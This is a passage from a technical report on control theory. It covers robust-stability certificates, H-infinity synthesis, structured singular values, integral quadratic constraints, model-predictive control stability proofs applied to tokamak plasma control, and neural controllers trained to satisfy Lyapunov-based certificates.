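This set leaves out errors in the growth rate, which matter for a tokamak. Doyle and colleagues require $P$ and $\tilde P$ to have the same unstable poles, and therefore the same growth rate. An engineer can cover an uncertain growth rate with another of their models, $P/(1 + W\Delta P)$, for which the test is $|WPS| < 1$. In the example, this model changes the growth rate to $\gamma(1 - W\Delta)$, and $|PS|$ peaks at 1. The loop with $k = 2$ therefore tolerates any growth-rate error below 100 per cent, which agrees with the limit of $2\gamma$ found earlier.

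### Fitting the set to the plant

Engineers can obtain $W$ from experiments. Doyle and colleagues suggest measuring the frequency response of a stable plant several times, fitting a nominal model and choosing a weight large enough to cover every measurement. They also show how to cover a delay of unknown length. At a given frequency $\omega$, delays from 0 to $\tau$ produce factors on an arc of the unit circle from 1 to $e^{-i\omega\tau}$, and the uncertainty set replaces this arc with a disk around 1. Most points in the disk don't correspond to any delay in this range, so a controller that must also stabilize the plants they represent may perform worse than necessary.

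The loss is sometimes small. In the toy loop with $k = 2$, a weight that exactly matches the worst delay error certifies delays up to $0.589/\gamma$, while the true delay margin is $0.605/\gamma$.

Stability also doesn't guarantee good regulation across the set. Under multiplicative uncertainty the sensitivity $|S|$ can grow to $|S|/(1 - |WT|)$. The toy loop with $k = 2$ has $|S| = 1$, so a 25 per cent model error can double the effect of slow disturbances even though the loop is far from unstable. Doyle and colleagues prove that the controller meets a required limit $|S| < 1/|W_1|$ on every plant in the set exactly when $|W_1S| + |WT|$ stays below 1.

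### H-infinity synthesis

The tests so far apply to an existing controller. H-infinity synthesis instead computes a controller that minimizes the peak of weighted closed-loop responses. It is named after the H-infinity norm, which is the peak gain of a stable linear system.

1. The designer writes a linear model and chooses weights. One weight is usually large at the frequencies where disturbances must be suppressed, and another describes the model error.
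2. The designer combines model and weights into a generalized plant, whose inputs are disturbances and set points and whose outputs are the weighted errors to keep small.
3. For a chosen level, an algorithm solves matrix equations or inequalities to determine whether any stabilizing controller keeps the peak gain below that level. If one exists, the solution supplies it.
4. The designer lowers the level until the algorithm finds no controller.

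Designers often minimize the peak of $\sqrt{|W_1S|^2 + |WT|^2}$. A value below 1 guarantees stability on the whole set and good performance on the nominal model. A value below about 0.71 also guarantees performance on the whole set. This threshold is conservative, so some controllers above it still pass the exact test.

An unstable plant imposes limits that no controller can remove. For every stabilizing controller, $T = 1$ at the unstable pole $\gamma$, so the peak of $|WT|$ is at least $|W(\gamma)|$. In particular, no linear controller can stabilize the toy plasma against a 100 per cent error at all frequencies.

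The result also depends heavily on the weights. If the designer of the toy loop assumes the same relative error at every frequency, the best choice is to raise $k$ without limit, because the peak of $|T|$ is $k/(k-1)$, which falls as $k$ grows. The delay margin then approaches zero. The certificate is still correct because its uncertainty set contains no delays. Even a very short delay produces a relative error of 200 per cent at the frequency where it reverses the sign of the signal, and the set excludes errors that large.

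Robust-control synthesis assumes a linear plant and actuators without limits. For example, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) designed the controller in *Robust control design for multi-input multi-output plasma shape control on EAST tokamak* using a linear model of a rigid plasma, and examined voltage limits in simulation.

### The structured singular value

Real plants have several uncertain parts, such as two actuators and a growth rate. Treating them as a single unknown block would allow errors in one part to depend on signals in another. The structured singular value $\mu$, which also gives the multi-loop disk margin, keeps the parts separate. Doyle and Safonov introduced it independently, according to *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (Ball, Groenewald and ter Horst, 2014).

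The engineer places the separate perturbations on the diagonal of a matrix $\Delta$. Everything else, including plant, controller and weights, goes into a matrix $M(i\omega)$ that connects the outputs of $\Delta$ back to its inputs. Then

$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\bar\sigma(\Delta) : \det(I - M\Delta) = 0\}},$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the largest amplification of a matrix and the minimum runs only over matrices with the stated structure. If the nominal loop is stable and $\mu$ is below 1 at every frequency, no perturbation of size up to 1 can destabilize it.

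A small example shows why structure matters. Let

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} \delta_1 & 0 \\ 0 & \delta_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is $1 - \delta_1\delta_2$, so only a perturbation of size at least 1 can cause instability, and $\mu = 1$. But $\bar\sigma(M) = 10$, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for perturbations up to 0.1. Much of this difference comes from the choice of units. Measuring one signal in a unit ten times larger replaces $M$ with $DMD^{-1}$, where $D$ is diagonal. This leaves $\Delta$ unchanged and makes both entries of $M$ equal to 1.

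This rescaling also provides the usual way to bound $\mu$:

$$\mu(M) \le \min_D \bar\sigma(DMD^{-1}).$$

*A Convex Characterization of Robust Stability* (2015) notes that the bound isn't tight in general, although it is tight for common structures when all entries of $M$ are nonnegative. Ball and colleagues explain the gap by showing that, in a broad setting, the bound is exact for an enlarged uncertainty set. A controller can therefore fail the test because of perturbations that the engineer did not intend to include.

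*dkpy* (2025), which describes a Python package for robust control, explains that in practice engineers evaluate the upper bound on a grid of frequencies. The bound is conservative at each grid point, but the calculation is strong evidence and not quite a proof, because a narrow peak from a poorly damped vibration can lie between two points.

Treating real parameters as complex is another source of conservatism. *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* (Doyle, 1985) treats real parameters as a special case. For example, a loop with characteristic equation $s^2 + 0.2s + 1 + \delta = 0$ moves like a damped mass on a spring, where $\delta$ is a change in stiffness. If $\delta$ is real and constant, the loop is stable whenever $\delta > -1$. If $\delta$ may be complex, the guaranteed range shrinks to about $|\delta| < 0.2$, because a spring force that is out of phase with the displacement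 can feed energy into the motion. The smaller range is correct for a mounting with unknown internal dynamics but very pessimistic for an ordinary spring of unknown stiffness.

### Integral quadratic constraints

Saturation and tanh units are known functions, so treating them as arbitrary blocks of bounded gain discards useful information. Replacing each unit with a linear gain and checking stability for every gain in a range does not always prove that the original system is stable. Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that this check was sufficient, and Kalman did so in 1957 under stricter conditions, but the lecture notes *Absolute stability, dissipativity and IQCs* record that both conjectures are false.

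Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, describe a general method that does give a proof. The engineer splits the loop into a stable linear part $G$ and a block $\Delta$ that contains everything nonlinear, time-varying or uncertain. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) then describes $\Delta$ by an inequality between its input $v$ and output $w$. For saturation with slope 1, $w$ always lies between 0 and $v$, so

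$$\int_0^\infty w(t)\,\bigl(v(t) - w(t)\bigr)\,dt \ge 0.$$

The next step is to show that signals passing through $G$ satisfy the opposite strict inequality. For this constraint, $\operatorname{Re} G(i\omega)$ must stay below 1 by a fixed margin at every frequency. Only the zero signal can satisfy both inequalities, so no other signal can circulate in the loop. To complete the proof, Megretski and Rantzer scale $\Delta$ by a factor that grows from 0 to 1. The loop is stable at 0 because $G$ is stable, and it stays stable as the factor grows if its equations remain solvable and the constraint continues to hold.

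More general constraints weight the signals differently at each frequency, and engineers can combine several of them. They find the combination by solving a linear matrix inequality, which covers all frequencies without a frequency grid. The solution includes a matrix $P$, as in the Lyapunov condition for linear loops. *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints*, by Seiler, Packard and Balas, develops this connection. However, some constraints hold only over infinite time. Megretski and Rantzer caution that the resulting function may then rise temporarily or become negative. Such a function doesn't directly provide a sublevel set.

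Megretski and Rantzer apply the method to a saturated loop with $P(s) = s^2/(s^3+2s^2+2s+1)$ and feedback gain $k$. Each row uses a different description of the same saturation, and the last row also includes an unknown delay.

| Description used in the proof | Certified gain |
|---|---|
| Output lies between 0 and the input | $k < 8.12$ |
| Also constant in time | $k < 8.90$ |
| Also odd and never decreasing | every $k > 0$ |
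| Gain at most 1, with an unknown delay | $k < 1.37$ |

Without delay, the loop is stable at every gain, so the first three limits differ only because their proofs use different amounts of information about the saturation. The limit of 1.37 is conservative if the delay is known to be short. If the delay can be any length, 1.37 is the best possible limit, because at every higher gain some delay destabilizes the loop.

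Megretski and Rantzer state that, in general, if no combination of the chosen constraints proves stability, some block satisfies all of them and destabilizes the loop. The loop may still be stable with the actual component, so an engineer who fails to find a proof can look for another constraint that the component satisfies before changing the controller.

Constraints must also account for how quickly a parameter can change. In the spring example, a stiffness that oscillates at twice the natural frequency can destabilize the loop once its amplitude exceeds about 40 per cent, although constant reductions of up to 100 per cent do not.

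The tanh controller needs a further restriction, because a constraint that only places its output between 0 and the input also allows a controller that does nothing, which would let the toy plasma run away. If the displacement is restricted to $|y| \le rU$, the controller's effective gain is at least $\tanh(kr)/r$. This exceeds 1 for exactly the displacements that $V = y^2$ certified. Junnarkar and colleagues use similar constraints for every unit of a network.

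### What a robust certificate promises

A robust-stability certificate proves that a specified controller stabilizes every plant in a set defined by a nominal model and limits on the size, structure and rate of variation of its errors. It covers every combination of errors within those limits, including combinations that were never simulated. It usually assumes that the controller runs exactly as written, so it covers rounding, sampling and saturation only if the model includes them. Without an estimate of the region of attraction, a certificate based on a linearized plant applies only to small deviations from the operating point.

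If a controller fails the exact multiplicative test, the set contains a plant that the controller doesn't stabilize, although that plant may not resemble the real one. If only an upper bound on $\mu$ exceeds 1, or a search for a Lyapunov function $V$ finds none, the controller may still stabilize every plant in the set.

Whether the real plant belongs to the set is an empirical question. Doyle and colleagues distinguish the physical system, an idealized description of it, the equations for that description, and the simplified equations used for design. Analysis can bound the error from the final simplification, but only measurements can test the earlier steps, and measurements cover a limited number of conditions. Doyle and colleagues conclude that moving from model to machine always requires a "leap of faith". If a loop with a correct certificate goes unstable in service, the plant, the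 controller or the starting state must have violated the proof's assumptions.

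## Model-predictive control: what the stability proofs assume and what is implemented

At every sampling instant, a model-predictive controller takes the latest measurement, uses a model to plan a finite sequence of inputs that minimizes a cost, applies the first input and then plans again. Engineers can include actuator limits directly in this optimization, whereas with PID or LQR they usually clip the command after it is computed. Model-predictive control (MPC) also has a well-developed stability theory, in which the optimal cost of the plan serves as the Lyapunov function. The usual proof requires conditions on how each plan ends, but engineers often omit these conditions in practice.

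### The standard proof

Let $x^+ = f(x,u)$ give the state one sample later. From the current state $x_0 = x$, the controller chooses inputs $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ to minimize

$$V_N = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) + V_f(x_N).$$

The stage cost $\ell$ penalizes error and effort at each step, as in LQR. The terminal cost $V_f$ accounts for what happens after the plan ends. The inputs must respect the actuator limits, and the last state $x_N$ must lie in a terminal set $X_f$ around the operating point.

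Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), in *Constrained model predictive control*, gave the standard account of the proof. It assumes that a simple backup controller $\kappa_f$ exists for states in the terminal set. This controller must respect the input limits, keep the state in the set and satisfy

$$V_f\bigl(f(x,\kappa_f(x))\bigr) \le V_f(x) - \ell\bigl(x,\kappa_f(x)\bigr).$$

Designers often obtain both $\kappa_f$ and $V_f$ from an LQR for the linearized plant. The backup controller need not ever run, but the proof depends on its existence:

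1. Suppose the controller has found an optimal plan and applied the first input. If the plant follows the model, the new state is the $x_1$ that the plan predicted.
2. The rest of the old plan, with the backup input $\kappa_f(x_N)$ added at the end, respects every limit and ends in the terminal set. The new optimization therefore has a solution, a property called recursive feasibility.
3. This shifted plan omits the stage cost already paid. By the inequality above, the added step costs no more than the resulting fall in terminal cost. The shifted plan is therefore cheaper than the old one by at least $\ell(x_0,u_0)$.
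4. The new optimal plan costs no more than the shifted one, so the optimal cost falls by at least $\ell(x_0,u_0)$ at every sample.

The optimal cost is therefore a Lyapunov function. The proof covers every state from which a feasible plan exists, often a much larger region than the terminal set, but it requires a stage cost that is positive everywhere except at the operating point. An economic cost such as energy use may not meet this condition, and *Inherently Robust Economic Model Predictive Control Without Dissipativity* (2024) describes the additional assumptions researchers have used in such cases.

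### How a short plan can destabilize a loop

Without control, the state of the plant $x^+ = 2x + u$ doubles at every step. Suppose the stage cost is $x^2 + 3u^2$ and there is no terminal cost or terminal set.

With a single stage cost, the input doesn't affect the state included in the cost, so the optimal input is zero and the deviation doubles. With two stage costs, the controller minimizes $x^2 + 3u^2 + (2x+u)^2$, which gives $u = -x/2$. The next state is $1.5x$, so the loop is still unstable. With three stage costs, $u = -8x/7$ and the next state is $0.857x$, so the loop is stable.

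For longer plans, write the optimal cost of $k$ stages as $p_k x^2$. Then

$$p_0 = 0, \qquad p_{k+1} = 1 + \frac{12\,p_k}{3+p_k}, \qquad x^+ = \frac{6}{3+p_{N-1}}\,x.$$

The sequence $p_k$ rises towards $5+\sqrt{28} \approx 10.29$, the solution of the Riccati equation that determines the LQR gain. With $10.29\,x^2$ as the terminal cost, the recursion starts at its limit, and the closed-loop factor is 0.451 at any horizon.

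| Cost to be minimized | Gain $K$ in $u=-Kx$ | Closed-loop factor | Lower gain limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stage | 0 | 2 | unstable |
| 2 stages | 0.5 | 1.5 | unstable |
| 3 stages | 1.143 | 0.857 | 0.875 |
| 4 stages | 1.447 | 0.553 | 0.691 |
| Any number of stages, Riccati terminal cost | 1.549 | 0.451 | 0.646 |

The last column applies the gain margin to MPC, which acts as a linear gain here because the example has no input limits. With three stages, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator delivers 12.5 per cent less than the command. With the Riccati terminal cost, it remains stable with a loss of 35 per cent.

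The two unstable controllers solve their optimization problems exactly, so a controller can be optimal for a finite-horizon cost and still be unstable. Neural policies trained on a finite-time reward carry the same risk, although their training runs usually cover many more steps than these controllers plan ahead.

Now suppose the input is limited to $|u| \le 1$. As with the toy plasma, this limits what any controller can recover, here to states with $|x| < 1$. The LQR command $-1.549x$ stays within the limit for $|x| \le 0.646$, so this interval can serve as the terminal set. A plan with $N$ inputs can reach it from any state with

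$$|x| \le 1 - \frac{0.354}{2^N}.$$

The guaranteed region extends to 0.823 with one planned input and to 0.989 with five. The terminal cost makes the controller stable near the operating point, and the longer plan enlarges the region from which it can recover.

### Proofs without terminal conditions

Terminal conditions take work to design for a nonlinear plant, and a terminal set can rule out starting states from which a short plan cannot reach it. Researchers have therefore looked for stability proofs that don't need terminal conditions. *Stability of Finite Horizon Optimisation based Control without Terminal Weight* (Chen, 2020) calls this "a well known challenging problem".

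Grüne (2016), in his course *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, covers both types of proof and introduces relaxed dynamic programming, in which the optimal cost need only fall by a fixed positive fraction of the stage cost at each sample, rather than by the whole stage cost. With three stages in the example, the optimal cost falls from $7.86x^2$ to $5.77x^2$. The decrease is 42 per cent of the stage cost $4.92x^2$, so the loop is stable.

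For most nonlinear plants, the optimal cost cannot be calculated this easily. The proof then assumes that, for every horizon, the optimal cost is at most $\gamma$ times the smallest stage cost possible at the current state. Under this bound, the stage costs along a long optimal plan must decay, so the cost beyond the end of the plan hardly matters. For the example plant, $\gamma = 10.29$, and a simple version of the argument guarantees stability for plans with at least 46 stages, although three are enough. Sharper bounds exist, but the calculated horizon can still be much longer than the plant needs.

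*Model predictive control: For want of a local control Lyapunov function, all is not lost* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2005) also studied stability when the terminal cost doesn't satisfy the usual decrease condition. In a 2013 paper that he called an "apologia" for terminal conditions, David Mayne argued for a terminal cost together with an explicit or implicit terminal constraint, and held that some design requirements can't be met without the constraint. A terminal constraint is implicit if the plan always ends inside the terminal set even though the optimizer doesn't enforce this.

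Under state constraints, this dispute concerns feasibility as well as convenience, because a controller without a terminal set can reach a state from which no feasible plan exists. For example, a car that must stay on the road can have a feasible five-second plan that ends just before a bend, at a speed too high to take it. A terminal set excludes such plans. *Stability and feasibility of state constrained MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, which cites Mayne's defence, looks for conditions under which a controller without this set still avoids such states.

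Both approaches must account for what happens after the plan ends. Terminal conditions require more design work, while a long horizon requires more computation at every sample. A terminal cost is therefore especially attractive for fast unstable plants, where the controller may have less than a millisecond to compute its command.

### When small disturbances defeat the proof

The standard proof assumes that the next state exactly matches the prediction. For linear plants with quadratic costs and linear inequality constraints, small prediction errors do little harm. Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2004), in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*, showed that this need not hold for nonlinear plants. The abstract of their earlier conference paper, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), lists two situations in which robustness can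 vanish completely: when the optimization has state constraints, and when it combines terminal constraints with a short horizon.

A plant with two states shows how a short horizon can cause this:

$$x_1^+ = x_1(1-u), \qquad x_2^+ = |x|\,u, \qquad 0 \le u \le 1,$$

where $|x|$ is the distance from the origin. Let the stage cost be $|x|^2+u^2$, and require each plan to reach the origin in exactly two steps. If $x_1$ isn't zero, the only feasible plan is $u=1$ followed by $u=0$. It moves the state first to $(0,|x|)$ and then to the origin, so the nominal loop is stable.

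If a disturbance adds $\varepsilon > 0$ to $x_1$ at every step, the state after the first input is $(\varepsilon,|x|)$ instead of $(0,|x|)$. The controller must again choose $u=1$, which moves the state to $(0,\sqrt{|x|^2+\varepsilon^2})$. The next disturbance makes $x_1$ nonzero again, so the state never gets closer to the origin, however small $\varepsilon$ is. With a three-step plan, the controller can first apply an input close to zero, which removes most of $x_2$, and then drive the small $x_1$ to zero.

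*On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions that exclude such failures. The model and costs must be continuous, the inputs must be bounded, and the stage cost must grow with the distance from the operating point. The backup controller must satisfy the standard conditions. The terminal set must have the form $V_f(x) \le \tau$ with $\tau > 0$, so it contains a neighbourhood of the operating point, whereas the terminal set in the example above is a single point.

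Under these conditions, sufficiently small disturbances and measurement errors $w$ leave the loop with

$$|x(k)| \le \beta(|x(0)|,k) + \sigma(\|w\|).$$

The term $\beta$ decays to zero as time $k$ increases, and $\sigma$ goes to zero as the largest error $\|w\|$ does. This property is called input-to-state stability. The proof relies on the backup controller moving states from the boundary of the terminal set into its interior, so that if a small error shifts the end of the plan, the plan still ends inside the set. Rawlings (2025) stresses in the lecture *Nonlinear model predictive control* that neither the optimal cost nor the control law has to be continuous.

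The theorem guarantees that a positive error bound exists but does not give a practical value for it. In the example with input limits, the bound can be very small near the edge of the feasible region. With a horizon of five inputs, full input takes the state from 0.989 to 0.978. An outward disturbance of 0.012 then pushes it past 0.989, where the optimizer has no feasible plan. A longer horizon enlarges the feasible region but reduces the disturbance tolerated at its new edge.

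### Tube MPC

Tube MPC starts from a disturbance bound that the designer chooses. The controller plans the path of an undisturbed model state $z$ with inputs $v$, and then applies

$$u = v - K(x-z).$$

The feedback term keeps the real state $x$ within a tube around the planned path. The optimizer plans with tighter limits than the real ones so that the feedback always has enough input left for corrections.

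Suppose the plant $x^+ = 2x+u$ also receives a disturbance of up to 0.1 per step. With feedback gain $K = 1.549$, the real state stays within $0.1/(1-0.451) = 0.182$ of the planned state $z$ if it starts within that distance. The feedback may need up to 0.282 of the input range, which leaves 0.718 for the plan. If the optimizer may start $z$ anywhere within 0.182 of the measured state, a sufficiently long plan can recover any state below 0.9. No controller can guarantee recovery from 0.9 or above against this disturbance.

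This guarantee holds for disturbances up to an explicit bound, which the theorem on inherent robustness doesn't provide. It fails if the true disturbance exceeds the bound, so designers tend to choose cautious bounds and give up some performance. Calculating the tube and the tightened limits can also be difficult for plants with many states. Mayne (2015) argues in *Robust and Stochastic MPC* that some proposals for robust and stochastic MPC are too complex and computationally demanding for the process industries, which he calls the largest user of MPC.

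### What industrial practice shows

In the best-known survey of industrial MPC, Joe Qin and Thomas Badgwell (2003) relied mainly on information from vendors and counted more than 4,500 applications, many of them in refineries and petrochemical plants. Researchers also cite a 2020 survey by Tariq Samad and colleagues as evidence of wide industrial use.

Such surveys are good evidence that companies find MPC useful. They are weaker evidence about stability, because a count of installations doesn't include how often a loop oscillated, how often operators switched it off or how close it came to instability. Vendors also have little reason to report unsuccessful projects. Many process plants are slow and open-loop stable, and MPC often only adjusts the set points of simpler controllers that keep working without it. Success on such plants is therefore weak evidence of how MPC would perform on a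 plant that can diverge in milliseconds.

Adoption figures also can't show whether terminal conditions matter, because engineers can choose long horizons and test controllers in simulation before using them. Industrial controllers depart from the standard proof's assumptions in other ways, some of which theory covers better than others.

Optimization for a nonlinear plant may not finish before the next sample. Allan and colleagues allow for this by giving the solver the shifted plan as a starting point, or warm start. The controller may then use any feasible plan whose objective value is no higher than the warm start's, provided it also meets an extra condition on that value near the operating point. Stability therefore doesn't require the optimal plan. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright (2011) likewise conclude that suboptimal MPC has the same inherent robustness as optimal MPC. However, the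 warm start ends with an input from the backup controller, so this argument doesn't apply if the designer has omitted the terminal conditions.

**Soft constraints.** A disturbance can make it impossible to keep a temperature or position within its limit. If the limit is hard, the optimizer then returns no plan. Engineers can instead allow violations and penalize them in the cost function. Allan and colleagues do this for the state constraints, with a penalty that enforces the limits whenever they can be met, but they keep the input limits and the terminal constraint hard. *Reformulating Nonrobust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* revisits the examples of zero robustness and compares penalty weights and horizon lengths in simulation.

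**State estimation.** The standard proof assumes that the controller knows the whole state, but in practice an observer often has to estimate part of it. The theorem of Allan and colleagues covers estimation errors only if they stay below a bound whose value it does not give. This condition is demanding because observer errors can be large at start-up and can grow when the model is wrong. In *Robust stabilization of discrete-time nonlinear systems by certainty equivalence output feedback*, Messina, Tuna and Teel directly analyse the combination of an observer and a controller that treats the estimate as the true state.

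### MPC on the TCV tokamak

In *First experimental demonstration of plasma shape control in a tokamak* (2025), Mele, Topalova and colleagues tested MPC on TCV, a medium-sized tokamak in Lausanne. To their knowledge, nobody had used MPC to control plasma shape in an experiment before. TCV's existing controller continued to stabilize the plasma's vertical position at 10 kHz, while the MPC adjusted some of that controller's set points every 2 milliseconds. The prediction model included the existing controller, so the MPC did not have to stabilize the vertical motion itself.

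The prediction horizon was 15 steps, or 30 milliseconds. The optimization problem had 48 decision variables and 480 constraints on the predicted coil currents. The design included few of the elements used in the standard stability proof.

| Ingredient of the proof | TCV shape controller |
|---|---|
| Terminal cost and terminal set | Neither |
| Exact model | Linear model at one equilibrium, reduced to 30 states |
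| Known state | Estimated by a Kalman filter, a type of observer |
| Optimal plan, or a feasible one no worse than the warm start | At most 15 solver iterations |
| Actuator limits in the plan | Coil currents limited, voltages not |

Mele and colleagues don't offer a stability proof. They tested the controller in nonlinear simulations and in preliminary experiments, where it ran for about 0.6 seconds while the plasma current and shape were held roughly constant. The shape errors settled within 0.1 seconds in both simulation and experiment, but the experiment also showed residual oscillations that the simulation had not predicted. Mele and colleagues suspect an interaction with the vertical stabilization controller, and suggest that a prediction model with more states might reduce it. The plant $x^+ = 2x+u$ is a poor analogy for this MPC's task because the inner loop already stabilizes the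 plasma. But an outer loop can still destabilize a stable inner one, so the unexplained oscillations deserve attention.

The solver took at most 0.48 milliseconds on randomly generated problems of the same size. This is good evidence that it can meet a 2-millisecond deadline, but doesn't guarantee that it will for every problem the plasma could produce. The solver was a modified dual method. Dual methods approach the solution through plans that violate some constraints, so if the solver is stopped early, its plan may exceed some current limits. The warm-start proof would not cover such a plan.

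Mele and colleagues tested current-limit handling only in simulation, where they lowered the limit on one coil from 4 to 2.5 kiloamperes. The controller stayed within the limit, redistributed the other currents and settled in a similar time. In separate experiments on the TCV hardware, Frattolillo, Mele and colleagues (2025) used online optimization to keep coil currents away from saturation, as reported in *Implementation of an ITER-relevant QP-based Current Limit Avoidance algorithm*.

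Later tokamak designs have a similar structure. *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* (Kumar, Clauser and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the common elements of tokamak MPC as a linearized model, a quadratic cost and hard actuator limits. *Observer-Based Model Predictive Control for Isoflux Regulation in the EXL-50U Spherical Tokamak* (Lu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate weight on the last predicted outputs, but no terminal set. Such a weight can serve as the terminal cost in the proof only if some backup controller satisfies the decrease condition. The EXL-50U controller limits only the coil voltages, so its optimization always has a feasible plan.

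Lu and colleagues tested this controller on a nonlinear simulator with measurement noise, a changed plasma configuration and one step of delay. It maintained regulation in all these cases. Its mean computation time was below 0.45 milliseconds, and at least 99 per cent of the computations finished within the 1-millisecond control period. A hard real-time guarantee would also require a bound on the slowest computation, or a safe command for the controller to use when it misses the deadline.

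## Neural controllers trained to satisfy a certificate

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights to raise a reward, but the reward does not require the loop to be stable. Researchers have therefore tried to build a certificate into training, so that the trained controller provably stabilizes a specified set of plants.

*A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory* (Kretchmar, 2000) was an early attempt to keep a neural controller stable while it learns. Kretchmar worried that a learning controller might try many unstable strategies on a real machine before it found a good one. His method treats the network's nonlinear units, and the changes that learning makes to its weights, as uncertainty. It then applies the structured singular value or integral quadratic constraints (IQCs), alternating between a stability phase and a learning phase. The guarantee covers the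 network while its weights are changing. Many later methods train in a simulator, where instability does no damage, and certify only a network with fixed weights.

### Separating the activations from the linear part

A network consists of matrix multiplications, which are linear, and activation functions, which are not. Junnarkar and colleagues collect all the activations into one block and write everything else as a linear system:

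$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{d\xi}{dt} &= A_k\xi + B_1w + B_2y,\\
v &= C_1\xi + D_{11}w + D_{12}y,\\
u &= C_2\xi + D_{21}w + D_{22}y,
\end{aligned} \qquad w = \phi(v).$$

Here $y$ is the measurement, $u$ the command and $\xi$ the controller's memory. The vectors $v$ and $w$ contain the inputs and outputs of all the activations. An ordinary layered network has no memory, and its $D_{11}$ only passes signals from each layer to the next. The form reduces to a linear controller when $w$ is zero. Junnarkar and colleagues leave out constant bias terms, which could shift the operating point.

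The form also allows an activation's input to depend on its own output, so the equation for $w$ may have no solution or several. For a unique solution, it is sufficient that the absolute values in each row of $D_{11}$ sum to less than 1 (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026, *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*). This condition works for common activations such as tanh and ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.

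### From activation bounds to a matrix inequality

The output of a tanh or ReLU unit always lies between zero and its input. This is a sector bound, and it gives the same constraint as saturation did earlier,

$$w_i(v_i - w_i) \ge 0.$$

The slope of these functions also stays between 0 and 1. The same inequality expresses this bound when applied to the difference between two inputs and the difference between their outputs. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses such incremental constraints to design controllers and notes that they make the result conservative.

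The toy plasma shows how the bounds lead to a proof. Its equation is $dy/dt = \gamma(y+u)$, and the linear controller $u=-2y$ stabilizes it. Suppose training adds one unit that reduces the command, so that $u = -2y + mw$ with $w=\phi(y)$ and $m>0$. Take $V=y^2$ and add the sector constraint, multiplied by $2\gamma m$, to its rate of change:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} + 2\gamma m\,w(y-w) = -2\gamma\left(y^2 - 2m\,yw + m\,w^2\right).$$

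If $m \le 1$, the right-hand side is never positive, and since the added term is never negative, $dV/dt$ cannot be positive. For $m<1$ the right-hand side is strictly negative away from zero, and the plasma settles. The proof requires only that a matrix with the entries $-2\gamma$, $2\gamma m$ and $-2\gamma m$ has no positive eigenvalue, and it holds for every activation within the sector. At $m=1$ the unit can cancel half of the linear gain, which is the lower gain limit found earlier.

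For a full network, Junnarkar and colleagues add one such term for each activation and another for the disk margin. With a single plant input, the condition is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(x^\top Xx\right) + \lambda_p\left(\alpha^2v_p^2-w_p^2\right) + 2\sum_i\lambda_i\,w_i(v_i-w_i) \le 0,$$

where $x$ contains the states of plant and controller, and $v_p$ and $w_p$ are the input and output of the unknown block in the disk margin. The inequality must hold for all values of $x$, $w$ and $w_p$. For a fixed controller it is a linear matrix inequality in $X$ and the non-negative multipliers $\lambda$, and a solution certifies the disk margin $\alpha$.

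The sector constraints in this test allow the activations to output zero, as they did for the tanh controller earlier, so the inequality must hold with all activations switched off. The linear controller that remains must therefore pass the same disk-margin test by itself. An ordinary layered network without biases has no such linear path, so it cannot pass on an open-loop unstable plant, however well it performs. A designer can add a linear path, choose activations whose effective gain never falls to zero, or, as before, restrict the proof to a region of states.

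### Alternating reinforcement learning and projection

In training, the controller's parameters must vary too. They multiply $X$ and the $\lambda$'s in the inequality, so the search is no longer convex and a solver may not find the best answer. Junnarkar and colleagues change variables so that the problem becomes convex in the transformed controller parameters, $X$ and the activation multipliers. Only the disk-margin multiplier $\lambda_p$ has to stay fixed. Each round of training then works as follows:

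1. A reinforcement learning step changes the controller to raise the reward.
2. A solver looks for an $X$ and multipliers that certify the changed controller. If it finds them, training continues from there.
3. Otherwise a semidefinite program, an optimization under matrix inequalities, finds the nearest certifiable controller in the transformed variables.
4. The algorithm keeps the $X$ and the activation multipliers from that solution and finds the controller closest to the changed one, now in the original parameters, that they certify.

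Because the projection minimizes the change in parameters rather than the loss of reward, the resulting controller is certified but may earn less reward than other certified controllers nearby.

*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a variant for recurrent controllers that first trains with a penalty for violating the Lyapunov condition and enforces the matrix inequality by projection only in a second stage. Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2026), in *LMI-Net*, instead build the projection into the network as a layer, so that training can account for its effect. They tested the layer by jointly designing controllers and certificates for a family of linear systems with disturbances. On test systems that differed from those in training, networks with the layer satisfied the inequalities much more often than networks trained with a penalty.

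### The flexible rod on a cart

Junnarkar and colleagues tested their method in simulation on a 1-kilogram cart carrying a flexible 1-metre rod with a small mass at its tip. The controller measures only the position of the tip and pushes the cart with up to 20 newtons. Each run lasts 2 seconds, or 2,000 time steps. The reward at each step is $e^{-|x|^2}+e^{-u^2}$, so the maximum total is 4,000.

The certified network had two memory states and 16 tanh units. It had to satisfy a symmetric disk margin of 0.353, which guarantees a gain margin of 3 dB and a phase margin of 20 degrees. The linear controller had the same requirement and training procedure.

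| Controller | Guaranteed disk margin | Approximate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Layered network | none | 3,000 |
| Recurrent network | none | 3,000 |
| Certified recurrent network | 0.353 | 2,250 |
| Certified linear controller | 0.353 | 1,500 |

Averaged over three training runs on one plant, the certified network earned about a quarter less reward than the uncertified network, but about 50 per cent more than the certified linear controller. The comparison covers only reward, so the uncertified networks may have had adequate margins that nobody had proved. The required margin was also modest. Meeting the aerospace standard of 6 dB and 45 degrees would need a symmetric disk margin of about 0.83, which would probably reduce the reward further.

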